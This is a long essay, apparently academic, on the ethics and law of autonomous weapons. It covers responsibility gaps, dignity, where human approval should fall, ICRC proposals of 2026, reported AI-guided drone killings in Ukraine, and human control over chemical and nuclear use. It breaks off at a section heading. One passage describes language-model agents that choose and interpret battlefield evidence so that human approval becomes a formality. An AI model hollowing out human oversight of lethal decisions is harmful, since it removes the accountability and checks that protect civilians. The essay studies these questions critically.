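1. *A war can be just only if someone can fairly answer for each death in it.* Sparrow regards this as the least respect an army owes its enemies. The relatives of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and why it happened, and without someone to hold responsible there can be no war-crimes trial. He allows that accidents sometimes leave nobody to blame, and objects only to a weapon that typically does so.
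2. *Nobody can fairly be blamed for something he could neither foresee nor control.* Matthias builds on the same principle, and Sparrow's main opponents accept it at least for the sake of argument.
3. *No person foresees or controls what an autonomous weapon attacks.* The programmers may have warned the army of the risk, and a learning system can go beyond what they wrote. The commander did not choose the target. The machine did, but it cannot suffer, so nobody can punish it. Sparrow compares it to a child soldier, who makes real choices without being fully responsible for them, and whose commander does not fully control them either.
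4. *So it is wrong to use such weapons.* The replies mostly accept that this would follow and attack the third premise.

One reply is that military law already holds people responsible for what machines do. As Schmitt explains, a person who programs a weapon to commit war crimes is guilty of them. An operator commits the crime of indiscriminate attack if he sends a weapon that cannot tell civilians from fighters into a place where they mix. Superiors are guilty too if they knew or should have known and did nothing. These rules cover malice and carelessness, but not an honest commander whose well-tested weapon fails in a way nobody foresaw. However, a soldier who makes an honest and reasonable mistake is not a criminal either.

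Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, goes further and argues that a commander can control the risk of a wrongful attack even when he doesn't control the attack itself. Himmelreich defines control over an outcome as meaning that it would happen in every relevantly similar situation if the commander gave the order, and in none if he didn't. Suppose a commander orders a drone to patrol a valley and attack lawful targets, and it bombs a surrendering column. He did not control that bombing, because in a very similar situation the drone might have recognised the surrender. But he did control whether the people in the valley faced, say, a 1% chance of wrongful attack, because his order exposed them to it and they would not have faced it otherwise. He can therefore be held responsible for exposing them to that risk.

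Himmelreich limits his claim to commanders who had a real choice about deploying the weapon, and he deals only with control, not with what a commander must know. That knowledge matters a great deal in practice, because a commander can hardly answer for a 1% risk if the figure comes from tests in a desert and he is fighting in a town. To know the risk, he needs a weapon that the army has tested in similar conditions, and he must keep it within them. Freezing the software before each mission would also help, because the weapon would then run the same software that the army tested.

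Sparrow concedes part of this. If a weapon's autonomy means only that it is sometimes unpredictable, he writes, using it is like firing long-range artillery, and the commander is responsible when a shell lands in the wrong place. He thought the autonomous weapons that existed in 2007 were still of this kind. The responsibility gap he describes arises when a machine makes its own choices in some stronger sense, which he leaves partly unexplained.

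In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose that the gap could be closed if a person of sufficiently high standing agreed in advance to take responsibility for whatever the machine does. This answers Sparrow's complaint that blaming the commander would be unfair, because the person accepts responsibility voluntarily. The victim's relatives would then know who is responsible, but still not why the machine killed that particular person.

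Filler (2026) argues in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* that the more pressing danger is commanders using machines as a pretext for surrendering their own responsibility. A theory that nobody is to blame could make that easier, so armies have a practical reason to name a responsible officer before launch, even if philosophers never settle whether the theory is right.

On the invented figures, Sparrow would have to prefer 20 wrongful attacks by people to 10 by a machine, because only the people can be blamed. He could reply that trials deter, so impunity makes wars crueller over time. But trials can only deter people, and under Schmitt's rules the people who choose where to send the machine would still face trial. Sparrow's argument is therefore weakest when the machine is safer than people, its error rate is known and it has a named commander.

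### Dignity: death by a process that grasps nothing

In the early 2010s, the philosopher Peter Asaro and the jurist Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, argued that it is wrong to leave a person's death to a process that does not understand what a life is, however accurate that process is. Sparrow (2016) develops a related objection in *Robots and respect*, though he grants that there is an ethical case for autonomous targeting in some settings.

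1. *An enemy is still a person, and anyone who kills him must treat him as one.* Sparrow takes this from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, for whom even hostility should be a relation between persons. Susanne Burri, another philosopher, doubts that a machine can violate it. A lion that hunts its prey is not being disrespectful, she argues, and neither is a robot that follows its program. But nobody sends the lion. The complaint is better understood as one against the people who release the weapon.
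2. *To treat someone as a person, one has to understand what killing him means.* A sniper may understand this very well. An officer who approves names from a list every few seconds may hardly think about it, so human approval does not guarantee what the argument asks for.
3. *When a machine selects the target, nobody decides that this person should die.* A reply to Sparrow, *Robots and Respect: A Response to Robert Sparrow* (2016), calls the difference between autonomous and accepted weapons illusory. A shell grasps nothing either. Gunners who fire at a map square by night never learn who is in it, and hardly anyone thinks that every barrage violates the dignity of the soldiers under it.

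If gunners' decision to shell a square counts as a decision to kill everyone in it, then a commander's decision to launch an autonomous weapon seems to count as a decision to kill everyone who fits its target profile. The best reply I can think of for the dignity argument is that an autonomous weapon sorts people into targets and non-targets, which a shell does not do.

 

An autonomous weapon uses shape, heat or movement to select one person and pass over another, whereas a shell kills whoever is there. Being sorted in this way may be an insult that shelling does not involve. This argument would apply only to weapons that select people, not to those that target missiles or empty vehicles.

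The dignity argument still applies if the machine is safer, because it does not depend on the machine making mistakes. It covers every attack on people, including the 990 lawful ones. But leaving the decision to soldiers would result in ten more wrongful attacks, and the victims of those attacks have dignity too. It is hard to explain to their families that they died so that enemy fighters could be killed by someone who understood what he was doing. An army can have both a human decision and fewer wrongful attacks if a person approves the machine's targets without adding errors. It must choose between them only where approval itself leads to deaths, for instance because it takes too long.

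### Right reasons: why the killer kills

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser published a different objection in 2015, arguing that a soldier who kills lawfully may still do wrong if he kills for a bad reason. They give the example of a racist who joins a just war because it lets him kill people he hates, but who obeys every rule.

1. *No set of rules can capture moral judgement, so a machine that follows rules will sometimes get it wrong.* This is less of an obstacle for machine learning than for hand-written rules. As Matthias explains, neural networks can learn distinctions that their trainers are unable to write down. What they learn may not amount to moral judgement, but the impossibility of writing the rules does not show that a machine must err more often than a soldier.
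2. *Even when a machine attacks the right target, it does not act for the right reason.* Robillard (2018), in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, thinks this rests on an incoherent picture of a machine that really makes decisions but bears no responsibility for them. If it is a true agent, it can have reasons and take the blame. If it is a tool, the reasons that matter belong to the people who built it and sent it. Sparrow's child soldiers are a difficulty for Robillard, because they do make decisions without bearing full responsibility, so there may be a middle ground after all.
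3. *Killing without the right reason is wrong to some degree.* Philosophers call such a wrong *pro tanto*, meaning that it counts against an act but other considerations can outweigh it.

This argument is weak when the machine is safer than the soldier, because the wrong it identifies can be outweighed. Ten fewer wrongful attacks in every thousand counts heavily in the machine's favour, and the people those attacks would have hit have little reason to care about the attacker's motives. The argument is stronger when the machine and the soldier are about equally accurate.

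### Restraint: refusal and mercy

In March 1968, American soldiers killed hundreds of villagers at My Lai in Vietnam. Hugh Thompson, an American helicopter pilot, landed between the troops and a group of villagers and told his crew to open fire on the Americans if they attacked the villagers. People who argue that human judgement restrains killing can cite Thompson's intervention, and those who disagree can cite the soldiers who carried out the massacre.

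1. *A soldier can refuse to kill.* IHL requires soldiers to disobey an order that is manifestly unlawful. They can also show mercy where the law would let them shoot. George Orwell, who fought in the Spanish Civil War, described holding his fire at an enemy who was running along a trench half-dressed, holding up his trousers, because he no longer saw a fascist but a fellow creature.
2. *A machine does neither.* Engineers could program a weapon to reject certain targets, such as hospitals. That would stop a reckless operator, but not a government that can order the engineers to remove the rule.
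3. *So replacing soldiers with machines takes a protection away from civilians.* It also takes away a danger, since the killers at My Lai were people as well, and soldiers also kill out of fear, anger and revenge. The lawyer Kevin Jon Heller argued in 2023 that critics of autonomous weapons imagine a soldier who sees clearly, thinks rationally and masters his emotions, and that few real soldiers are like this. Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, criticised his trust in technology, and Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, answered that they would probably never agree about what these weapons could achieve.

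A count of wrongful attacks leaves out much of what restraint achieves. The enemy soldier Orwell spared was a lawful target, so a machine that shot him would have made no error. Judging weapons by this count also means assuming that the people giving the orders want to obey the law. A ruler who wants his army to fire on a crowd needs many soldiers to comply, and some may refuse. With machines he needs only a few people to change the target profile, and a weapon with few wrongful attacks on its record would carry out the massacre accurately. Schmitt hopes that such programming is improbable and points out that it would be a crime, but a ruler who stays in power may never face a court.

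### Which kind of control each argument supports

| Argument | Control it supports if it succeeds | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Human limits set in advance, for a short time and a small area | A person must judge how much civilian harm is acceptable, and that judgement soon goes out of date |
| Responsibility | Human limits set in advance by a named commander | He can answer for a risk that he understands and chooses to impose |
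| Dignity | Approval of every human target | The killer owes recognition to each person |
| Right reasons | Approval of every human target, unless a good reason for the mission is enough | Somebody must have the right reason for the killing |
| Restraint | A power to stop, in the hands of several people | Both refusal and mercy consist in not firing |

The arguments from law and responsibility could support a stricter requirement than the table shows when conditions change too fast for any limit set in advance to stay reasonable. In a crowded town, a person might then have to approve each attack, because nobody could have judged the harm or the risk an hour earlier. In an empty stretch of sea, a limit on area and time would satisfy the same arguments.

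Sparrow accepts that requiring human approval for each attack would avoid his problem in the short to medium term, but he doubts that armies will keep the requirement. Fighting may become too fast for people, enemies can jam the radio link, and a country that requires approval may lose to one that doesn't. These pressures may lead armies to drop the requirement, but they give them no moral reason to do so.

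Human approval may also become a formality even where it is still required. Sparrow gives the example of a fighter pilot whose computer turns radar data into icons marked friend or foe. The pilot decides to fire based on a classification that he has no time to check. In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain*, Davidovic (2026) sees a deeper version of this problem in agents built on language models. Such an agent plans its own steps, directs sensors, examines the results and tries again until it classifies the task as complete.

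In one of Davidovic's examples, a commander asks which of several trucks is carrying a hostage. The agent searches all the sensor data, finds that three cameras caught a little blue matching the hostage's clothes, and reports the likely truck. If an officer then orders a strike on a different truck, a person has approved the target, but the agent chose what evidence to look for and interpreted it. Davidovic concludes that armies cannot justifiably use such agents to combine battlefield data or manage a battle where lives are at stake, now or in the foreseeable future. She reasons from how the agents work and does not measure how officers use them. She also notes that it is unclear how far armies have got with such uses, although the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for agents in everything from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes.

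Her conclusion applies to only some military software. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) warn that an objection to one kind of military AI need not apply to another. The dignity argument concerns machines that select people to kill, so it gives no reason to reject software that translates intercepted messages. The responsibility argument does apply to translation software, because a bad translation can lead an officer to attack the wrong house.

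### What the public thinks

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports the results of a January 2026 Ipsos survey of 1,000 people in each of nine countries: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated six military uses of AI, chosen to vary in lethality and automation, from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate).

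| | Decision support | Human in the loop | Autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-lethal | Find enemy supply routes in satellite images | Recommend safe evacuation routes | Control drones that disrupt enemy communications |
| Lethal | Identify possible targets for future air strikes | Suggest ways to attack during combat | Detect and destroy enemy units without human intervention |

In every country, people rated the lethal uses lower on average than the non-lethal ones. The difference was larger in Europe and smaller in China and Taiwan. Ratings of the lethal uses also fell as automation rose, and the autonomous lethal system was rated lowest in every country. Its average rating was still at or above 4, the middle of the scale, in eight of the nine countries. The exception was the United Kingdom, where it was 3.89.

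Jungherr and colleagues also asked whether people objected on principle to machines making life-and-death decisions. On a common scale from negative to positive, the link between that objection and support was −0.02, practically zero, for all six uses together and −0.17 for the autonomous lethal system alone. Belief in the general benefits of AI had a much stronger link with support, at 0.63 for the six uses and 0.74 for the autonomous lethal system. Many people therefore seem to judge military AI largely by what they think of AI in general.

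The wording of the questions limits what the ratings show about human control. Only the description of the autonomous lethal system included the words "without human intervention", so that reminder may explain some of the drop. The description of the human-in-the-loop lethal use did not mention that a person would approve the attack. The autonomous system was also defensive, and a weapon that hunts people in enemy territory might have scored lower.

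More importantly for Arkin's case, the researchers did not tell respondents how many civilians each system would harm, so the survey cannot show whether people would accept a machine that halves wrongful attacks. Earlier research that Jungherr and colleagues cite found that some people oppose autonomous weapons on principle, while others' opposition depends on the results they expect.

Public opinion may have a role in law. The Martens clause, which dates from 1899 and also appears in Additional Protocol I, appeals to the "dictates of public conscience" to protect people in cases that treaties do not cover. Human Rights Watch wants states to apply it when they review new weapons. Schmitt considers it a last resort with little remaining use, because treaties now regulate weapons in such detail. Even on Human Rights Watch's broader reading, ratings above the midpoint of the scale in eight countries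 are poor evidence that the public conscience condemns autonomous weapons.

Governments can use surveys to learn which weapons their voters will tolerate, and this one suggests that voters would most resist autonomous killing. It cannot settle whether the dignity argument is sound, because a majority may be wrong about what it owes to others. Jungherr and colleagues also excluded countries with active war zones, such as Ukraine, so the ratings come mostly from people unlikely to face either an autonomous weapon or the soldier it would replace.

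## Where in the attack the human decision should fall

People set limits, approve targets and call off strikes at different moments in an attack, and they know different things at each. An army hunting the truck-mounted rocket launcher near a village could place a control point at four main stages: when its staff write the target profile, when an analyst nominates a particular vehicle, when a commander launches the weapon, or in the last seconds before impact.

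| Place | What a person can know | What can change afterwards | Can the person undo the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target profile | How launchers appear to the sensors, and which civilian vehicles look similar | Nearly everything about the scene, including what civilians drive | Easily before launch, but a mistake that nobody spots goes into every weapon with that profile |
| Nomination | What the intelligence shows about this vehicle and its surroundings | The vehicle may move, or its crew may abandon it | Easily, by taking it off the list |
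| Launch | The latest report on the area and the expected flight time | The crew may surrender, or a child may walk up to the truck | Only if the weapon can still receive an order to abort |
| Last seconds | What the camera shows, such as a child or raised hands | Very little | Only by diverting the weapon before it hits |

Later decisions use fresher information, but usually less of it. An operator watching a weapon's final approach to a truck may see a child who arrived after analysts nominated the truck as a target. But he probably can't tell from the video whether the truck belongs to the enemy or how much its loss would matter, which the analysts may have spent hours working out from other sources. Careful nomination and a check in the last seconds therefore can't replace each other.

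When an autonomous weapon strikes a vehicle, no person has chosen that particular vehicle. The ICRC treats each strike as an attack that begins when a person activates the weapon, much as some rules on mines apply from the moment soldiers lay them. It reasons that people have no further opportunity after activation to judge whether the attack is lawful. Sari doubts that they can complete that judgement at activation. He divides the duty to verify a target into four parts: gathering information, assessing its reliability, classifying the target in law and singling out the actual person or object. Nobody can single out something that the weapon has yet to find, so he concludes that part of the duty remains after launch. If he is right, whether the attack is lawful depends partly on how well the weapon distinguishes one vehicle from another, however carefully the commander set its limits.

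People are the hardest targets to judge in advance, because a soldier who surrenders or collapses from a wound gains legal protection within seconds. Countries do not agree on a single sign of surrender. The ICRC notes that Belgium and France take a white flag to mean surrender, while Canada and the United States take it as a request to talk. A soldier putting down his rifle to raise his hands may also look to a sensor like a soldier lifting his rifle to fire.

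### Permission and veto

The human decision can work as a permission, where the attack goes ahead only if a person says yes, or as a veto, where it goes ahead unless a person says no. The two give opposite results when the person says nothing, perhaps because he is overloaded, dead or out of radio contact.

Suppose software proposes 20 attacks in an hour and the officer on duty has time to examine 12. If each attack needs his permission, the other eight don't happen, but if he has only a veto, they go ahead unexamined. A permission also leaves a record that someone acted, whereas an unused veto looks the same whether the officer studied the target or never looked at it.

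Whether an attack should require a human's permission or only allow a veto depends on the harm that could follow if the human doesn't decide in time. An army that fails to approve a strike on a parked launcher may get another chance tomorrow, although the launcher may fire again first, but a ship's crew may lose the ship if they fail to approve the interception of a missile. An army can also combine the two by requiring permission at launch and allowing a veto in flight. If the radio link then fails, nobody can veto the attack and it proceeds on the original permission, which is only as good as the commander's knowledge when he gave it.

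### Limits that can stand in for later approval

When nobody will be able to approve the strike itself, a commander can restrict in advance what the weapon might hit. Four limits do most of this work:

- **Type of target.** Some targets have few civilian lookalikes. A weapon tuned to the sound and shape of an enemy submarine is unlikely to hit a merchant ship, in the ICRC's example, but one that hunts converted utility trucks may well hit similar trucks full of fleeing civilians.
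- **Area.** A small area contains fewer people, and a commander can have all of it scouted.
- **Duration.** The less time the weapon is active, the less the scene can change after the scouting.
- **Number of attacks.** A cap limits the damage if the other limits fail.

A rough calculation shows how area and duration together affect the chance that the munition will encounter a lorry it mistakes for a launcher. The loitering munition over the town was limited to four square kilometres, forty minutes and one attack. Suppose that at takeoff the area contains no lorries that the software would mistake for a launcher, but that such lorries arrive at random, on average one per square kilometre every eight hours. The expected number of arrivals during the mission is 4 × 40/480, or one third, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−1/3), about 28%. If the commander halves both the area and the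 time, the chance falls to about 8%. The cap on attacks doesn't change these chances, but it stops the munition from hitting a second lorry.

The result depends heavily on the arrival rate. If ten times as many lorries come at midday, the chance under the original limits rises to about 96%. A commander who knows only the area and the time therefore has little idea of the risk he is imposing.

The ICRC would also require that no civilians be present and that a supervisor be able to intervene in time. It reports that most autonomous weapons now in use already operate where there are no civilians or where barriers keep civilians out, and that a person supervises almost all of them in real time. Mines are the main exception. An earlier ICRC statement (2022) said that limits on area, duration and scale are meant to enable human judgement "in relation to a specific attack". By that test, the limits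 are too loose if the commander cannot picture the attack he is authorising.

Some military researchers want to move the decision further from the strike. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues argue in *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) that "control" assumes simple machines and constant supervision. They propose treating advanced systems more like junior officers in Western armies. The commander sets the purpose, the constraints and the acceptable risk, and leaves the method to the subordinate. That works with people because a lieutenant who finds families in the street can see that the order no longer fits its purpose. Hepworth and colleagues answer "yes and no" to whether machines can meet several of the principles behind this style of command.

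### The Red Cross proposals of August 2026

Shortly before the UN experts' final session, the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) set out which decisions the ICRC thought no commander should be free to make. It endorsed most of the chair's draft and made three main demands about targets and effects.

The first was to keep the draft's ban on using weapons whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. In its longer position paper, the ICRC applies this idea to weapons whose workings nobody can explain and to weapons that keep learning after activation. It would probably also cover complex swarms, whose behaviour a commander can predict only as a range of probabilities.

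The second was a ban on autonomous weapons aimed at people. It would cover any weapon whose target profile represents a person and any weapon "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", wording close to that of the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines. The ICRC was concerned about the difficulty of recognising surrender, and also feared that police forces would adopt such weapons and that armed groups and criminals would acquire them.

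The third would restrict all remaining autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature, such as tanks, warships, missiles and military radars. Other things become lawful targets only through their use, location or purpose, like a hotel that houses troops or a bridge that the enemy is about to cross. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers and then goes back to carrying civilians before the weapon strikes. A tank's status doesn't change in this way. Earlier versions of the chair's text included the restriction, but the July draft left it out.

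These rules would still let an autonomous weapon kill a tank's crew, because the weapon's target profile describes the tank. A crew member may be wounded or trying to surrender, so distinguishing between people and objects reduces the risk of killing such a person but doesn't remove it. An attack on the tank could also kill a family sheltering beside it, so the ICRC also wants these weapons kept away from civilians.

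The proposals have not been adopted. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the ICRC repeated its call for both bans after the November conference. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* adds Israel to the United States and Russia as opponents of binding rules.

### Speed: missile defence

Crews of the Phalanx, the US Navy's anti-missile gun, give it permission to fire when they switch it to automatic. After that they can only stop it from firing, and they may be too slow to do so.

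A decision made in advance is easiest to accept for a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles. An incoming missile is a military objective by nature, few civilian objects resemble it, and waiting for approval could kill everyone aboard. The main danger is that the radar mistakes a friendly or civilian aircraft for an attacker, so the decision to switch the gun on should depend on what other air traffic is nearby. The Red Cross proposals would allow such systems.

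Ukraine faces the same problem with drones. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief says Ukraine's Octopus interceptor can destroy incoming drones without a person approving each interception, and argues that insisting on approval during a mass attack could kill more soldiers and civilians. In June 2026, however, Ukraine's defence ministry described new interceptors whose operators still pick the target and order the attack, according to Outlook India (2026). Either approach can be reasonable, depending on how many drones arrive at once.

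The need for speed is a weaker argument against human review in attack than in defence. A launcher may drive off within minutes, so delay can still mean losing the target, but minutes are often enough for a person to look at it. If an army lacks that time because it wants to strike hundreds of other targets the same day, it has chosen the pace itself.

### Jamming: a drone that loses its link

Both sides in Ukraine jam radio and satellite signals, so an army has to decide before launch what a drone will do when its link fails. It has three main options:

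- The drone aborts. No strike happens without a person, but an enemy with a good jammer can stop every attack.
- The drone carries on towards an object that the operator has already chosen. The operator's permission stands, though he can no longer cancel.
- The drone looks for a target itself. Nobody has approved the object it hits, and nobody can stop it.

The second option is already common. Kramer (2026) reports in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that several Russian and Ukrainian models use AI for the "last mile", after a remote pilot has selected the target. Software can also get a drone through jamming without choosing a target. IBTimes Australia's *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* describes Ukrainian intelligence findings that Russia's V2U drone compares its camera's view with stored pictures of the ground, probably to rely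 less on satellite navigation. The V2U reportedly selects targets as well, but that is a separate function.

Jamming is therefore a strong reason to let a drone steer itself to a target that a person has chosen. It justifies letting the drone choose the target itself only when no operator can find the target before the link fails, as with a mobile launcher behind enemy lines. An army that can't reach such launchers may lose many people to their rockets. But if a drone starts choosing its own targets whenever it loses contact, the enemy can end human control by jamming the link.

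Defenders of onboard recognition also argue that it improves safety. Kramer notes that such a drone can be more accurate than one flying to preset coordinates. Some experts think future weapons should be required to carry AI, because an artillery shell has no check on what it will hit. The safety argument is strongest when the software can only hold fire, because software that can also pick a new target may cause some mistakes while preventing others.

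### Manpower: too few pilots

Drone pilots have become prime targets. According to The Cipher Brief, one Ukrainian brigade reported losing up to 70% of its drone operators in a single week to Rubicon, an elite Russian drone unit. Evacuating a wounded soldier takes one to three days. Frontline units have 50–60% of the soldiers they should have, and some have only 30%. An attack drone can cost as little as $400, so units may run out of trained people well before they run out of drones.

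*Ukranian Drones* reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's first deputy prime minister and later its defence minister, warned that the country had to field AI-powered drones in large numbers quickly or risk defeat. If a country in that position requires a person to approve every attack, it may make fewer attacks and lose ground, which also leads to deaths. It is unlikely to keep a rule that ignores this risk.

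The danger to pilots and the shortage of pilots call for different remedies. In late 2025, Ukraine's armed ground robots held frontline positions for 45 days while people controlled them from safe places and reloaded them every 48 hours. Remote control can therefore protect operators while still letting people choose the targets, but it doesn't reduce the number of operators needed. Reducing that number requires each operator to handle many weapons, and at some point the operator can no longer approve each attack.

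The Cipher Brief proposes that armies require human permission for slow, high-stakes decisions and use supervised autonomy for rapid defence. For each type of mission, an army would record where humans take part in the decision, why, and what risk it accepts with that arrangement. It would at least have to acknowledge when it has given up a control point. The proposal doesn't settle what should happen in a fast attack on targets that may have civilians nearby.

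### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

In the Zaporizhzhia strike of 6 July 2026, a small Russian Molniya drone hit a wall near the petrol station and exploded, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men aged 41 and 48. The evidence that software chose the drone's final target is stronger on some points than on others.

| Standing of the claim | Claim |
|---|---|
| Reporters saw it | Two drones that had failed to explode in Russian attacks each contained a small computer, which Nvidia confirmed was its Jetson Orin |
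| Ukrainian investigators reported it | The drones had cameras but no antennas for an operator's signals; the fatal drone flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting; an unencrypted computer held pictures of the terrain and code for recognising targets such as propane tanks |
| Officials and experts inferred it | No person guided the fatal drone at the end, and its software had most likely picked out the propane tanks |
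| Nobody has publicly established it | Which object, if any, the software had selected before the crash |

Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the New York Times investigation, notes that the wreckage of the fatal drone does not appear in the newspaper's article, although investigators said they had examined it. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* observes that a missing antenna doesn't prove that a drone chose its own target, because it could have been following a preset route. The code is better evidence, but it shows only what the drone could recognise and attack, not what it was doing when it crashed. Russia has not publicly confirmed how the drone worked.

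The drone also never reached its presumed target. It failed to get round a building near the station, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*. The immediate cause of the deaths may therefore have been bad steering, which could also have brought down a drone flying to fixed coordinates. An operator with a live picture might have avoided the building or seen the people near it.

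But he might equally have flown on into the propane tanks. Local air-defence officials told Kramer that Russia had been testing these drones on petrol pumps and propane tanks, which are civilian objects, as well as on military recruitment centres. If the officials' account is right, people had trained the software to attack such tanks, chosen the station and launched the drone, so they had made decisions at three of the four places and only the last decision was missing. Requiring approval in the last seconds would have given one more decision to the side that had already chosen to attack a petrol station.

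A ban on weapons aimed at people would not cover this drone, because its profile described propane tanks, but the proposed restriction to military objectives by nature would. Existing law forbids attacks on civilian objects, but the proposed rule would be easier to enforce. An inspector who found "propane tank" in the code would not need to ask whether the army had reason to think this particular station supplied its enemy.

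### Drones without a link near Chasiv Yar

In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who owns a Ukrainian drone company, told New Scientist that his drones had killed Russian soldiers without human direction during a 2024 trial, which he said his company had not repeated. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the trial near the contested town of Chasiv Yar, around mid-2024. The drones flew to the front line and switched to what the company called "Terminator mode". "Everything it sees will be killed," Kokhanovskyy said, as quoted in AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*.

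No video or other direct record shows what the drones attacked. According to AI Directory, piloted drones later searched the area and found "a couple" of dead Russian soldiers, and the team concluded that its drones had killed them. That is plausible, but soldiers near Chasiv Yar were also dying from other causes, and the account comes from a man who makes the product.

The reports also differ on the drones' communications link. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* describes ten drones that were "cut off" from their communications, which could mean that operators had a veto until then. Kokhanovskyy himself said there was "no connection to the drone at all", which suggests that nobody could intervene once the drones had left.

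By his account, the people involved chose the area and the moment of launch, and the profile was close to "anyone there". They might have had good reason to believe that only Russian soldiers were in that area. They could not have known whether a particular soldier would be wounded or trying to surrender when a drone found him, and they could not find out afterwards without a recording. The ICRC warns that using such weapons in swarms or on a large scale could break the ban on fighting so as to leave no survivors.

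In August 2026 the UN secretary-general and the president of the Red Cross said that the world was "dangerously close" to letting machines target humans, Al-Monitor (2026) reported. If Kokhanovskyy is right, machines had already targeted humans two years earlier. That would weaken the ICRC's argument that a ban would simply write present practice into law, though one trial by one company does not amount to a general practice. A Ukrainian commander told New Scientist that in his unit a person still picks the target and starts the attack. But Fedorov has said that Ukraine's forces are testing systems in Russian-annexed Crimea that select targets independently. Meduza knew of no reported deaths from those tests.

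## Chemical release and nuclear launch

A commander can limit a drone to a few streets and an hour because it does its damage in one spot, and an operator can sometimes call it off. Gas drifts with the wind, and nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch. Some people who accept an automatic gun on a warship therefore want a person to decide whether to release gas or launch a nuclear missile, however reliable automated systems become.

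### The irreversibility argument

1. *Nobody can take the act back.* Once the gas is in the air or the missile has left its silo, new information comes too late.
2. *It harms people whom nobody has assessed.* Analysts may have studied one gunman or one missile base, but the gas reaches whoever is nearby and fallout can reach other countries.
3. *It may start a wider war.* A government that detects a launch may fire back before it learns that the launch was a mistake.
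4. *So one false positive costs more than speed could ever gain, and a person must decide.*

The first step is limited as an argument because a fatal shooting by mistake is also irreversible. A nuclear launch differs in how many people it kills and in how other governments may respond. Most people recover from tear gas, so the argument for tear gas depends mainly on the second step.

The conclusion also doesn't follow from the premises. If false positives are catastrophic, that is a reason to minimise them by whatever means, so if software made fewer mistakes than people, the same premises would favour the software. The argument better supports requiring both to agree. If a warning system raises a false alarm in one of every 1,000 quiet periods, and an officer wrongly confirms one false alarm in ten, acting only when both agree cuts the rate of false positives to one in 10,000 quiet periods,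 provided the officer has some evidence besides the system's screen.

Critics reply that delay also kills people, and a second check does cause the army to miss some attacks and respond later to the rest. If the system detects 99% of real attacks and the officer believes 95% of those warnings, the army responds to only about 94% of real attacks. How much this matters depends on what is lost during the wait and whether anything else could protect people in the meantime, so it differs between a hostage siege, a burning engine room and a missile warning.

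### What the chemical weapons treaty forbids

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, 193 member states promise never under any circumstances to develop, stockpile or use chemical weapons. The OPCW in The Hague oversees the treaty, and its *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021) stresses that the ban extends beyond the chemicals the treaty names. Any toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as medicine, industry or law enforcement, and holds types and quantities that fit that purpose. Devices specially designed to harm people with such chemicals also count as weapons.

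A drone built to spread poison gas is therefore illegal before anyone considers releasing the gas. Requiring an officer to approve each release would not make it legal, because the officer could not lawfully approve one. The question of who should decide arises only for uses the treaty does not prohibit.

The main exception is riot control. The Chemical Weapons Convention describes riot-control agents, such as tear gas and pepper spray, as chemicals whose irritating or disabling effects appear quickly and disappear soon after exposure ends. Police may use them, but armies may not use them "as a method of warfare". A common explanation for this ban is that soldiers cannot tell whether a cloud of gas is tear gas or something deadly, and may retaliate with something worse. In November 2024 the OPCW reported finding a riot-control agent in a grenade and in soil from a trench on the Ukrainian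 front. It did not say who had used it, but Ukraine accuses Russia of dropping such grenades from drones.

The United States reads the ban more narrowly than many of its allies do. A 1975 executive order permits a few defensive uses in war, such as rescuing downed aircrew, but only with the president's advance approval. This is a very senior control point for some of the mildest chemicals an army could carry, presumably because of how an enemy might respond.

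### The Moscow theatre and the 2021 decision

In October 2002, Chechen militants held hundreds of hostages in a Moscow theatre. Russian forces ended the siege by filling the hall with a chemical that acts on the central nervous system, and 129 hostages died, according to an American statement quoted in LatestLY's *Nations Vote 85-10 for Ban on Developing Aerosol Nerve Agents*.

The siege is a hard test for the argument about delay because the militants had explosives and were threatening to use them, so waiting might have led to more than 129 deaths. It is also a hard case for anyone who relies on human control, since people made every decision in Moscow and the gas still affected both the hostages and their captors.

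On 1 December 2021 the treaty's members adopted a decision on such chemicals by 85 votes to 10. According to the US government's *Condition 10(C) Report*, the decision affirms that spreading them as an aerosol is inconsistent with the law enforcement purposes the treaty permits. The report says the United States led the effort partly because it suspected Iran and Russia of pursuing these chemicals for offensive use.

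Iran and Russia both objected. Iran's delegation to the OPCW complained in March 2021 that the draft had "major technical ambiguities and legal uncertainties". According to TASS, Russia's envoy said that the decision did not specify which chemicals it covered and that about 10,000 such substances exist, many of them used in farming and medicine. That objection is mostly misplaced, because the decision concerns spreading a chemical over people in policing and does not restrict medical or agricultural use. Russia's argument that the decision contradicts the treaty is harder to dismiss. A majority vote can record how most members interpret the treaty, but it does not amend it, and a government that voted against may keep to its own interpretation.

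### Tear gas and pepper rounds from drones

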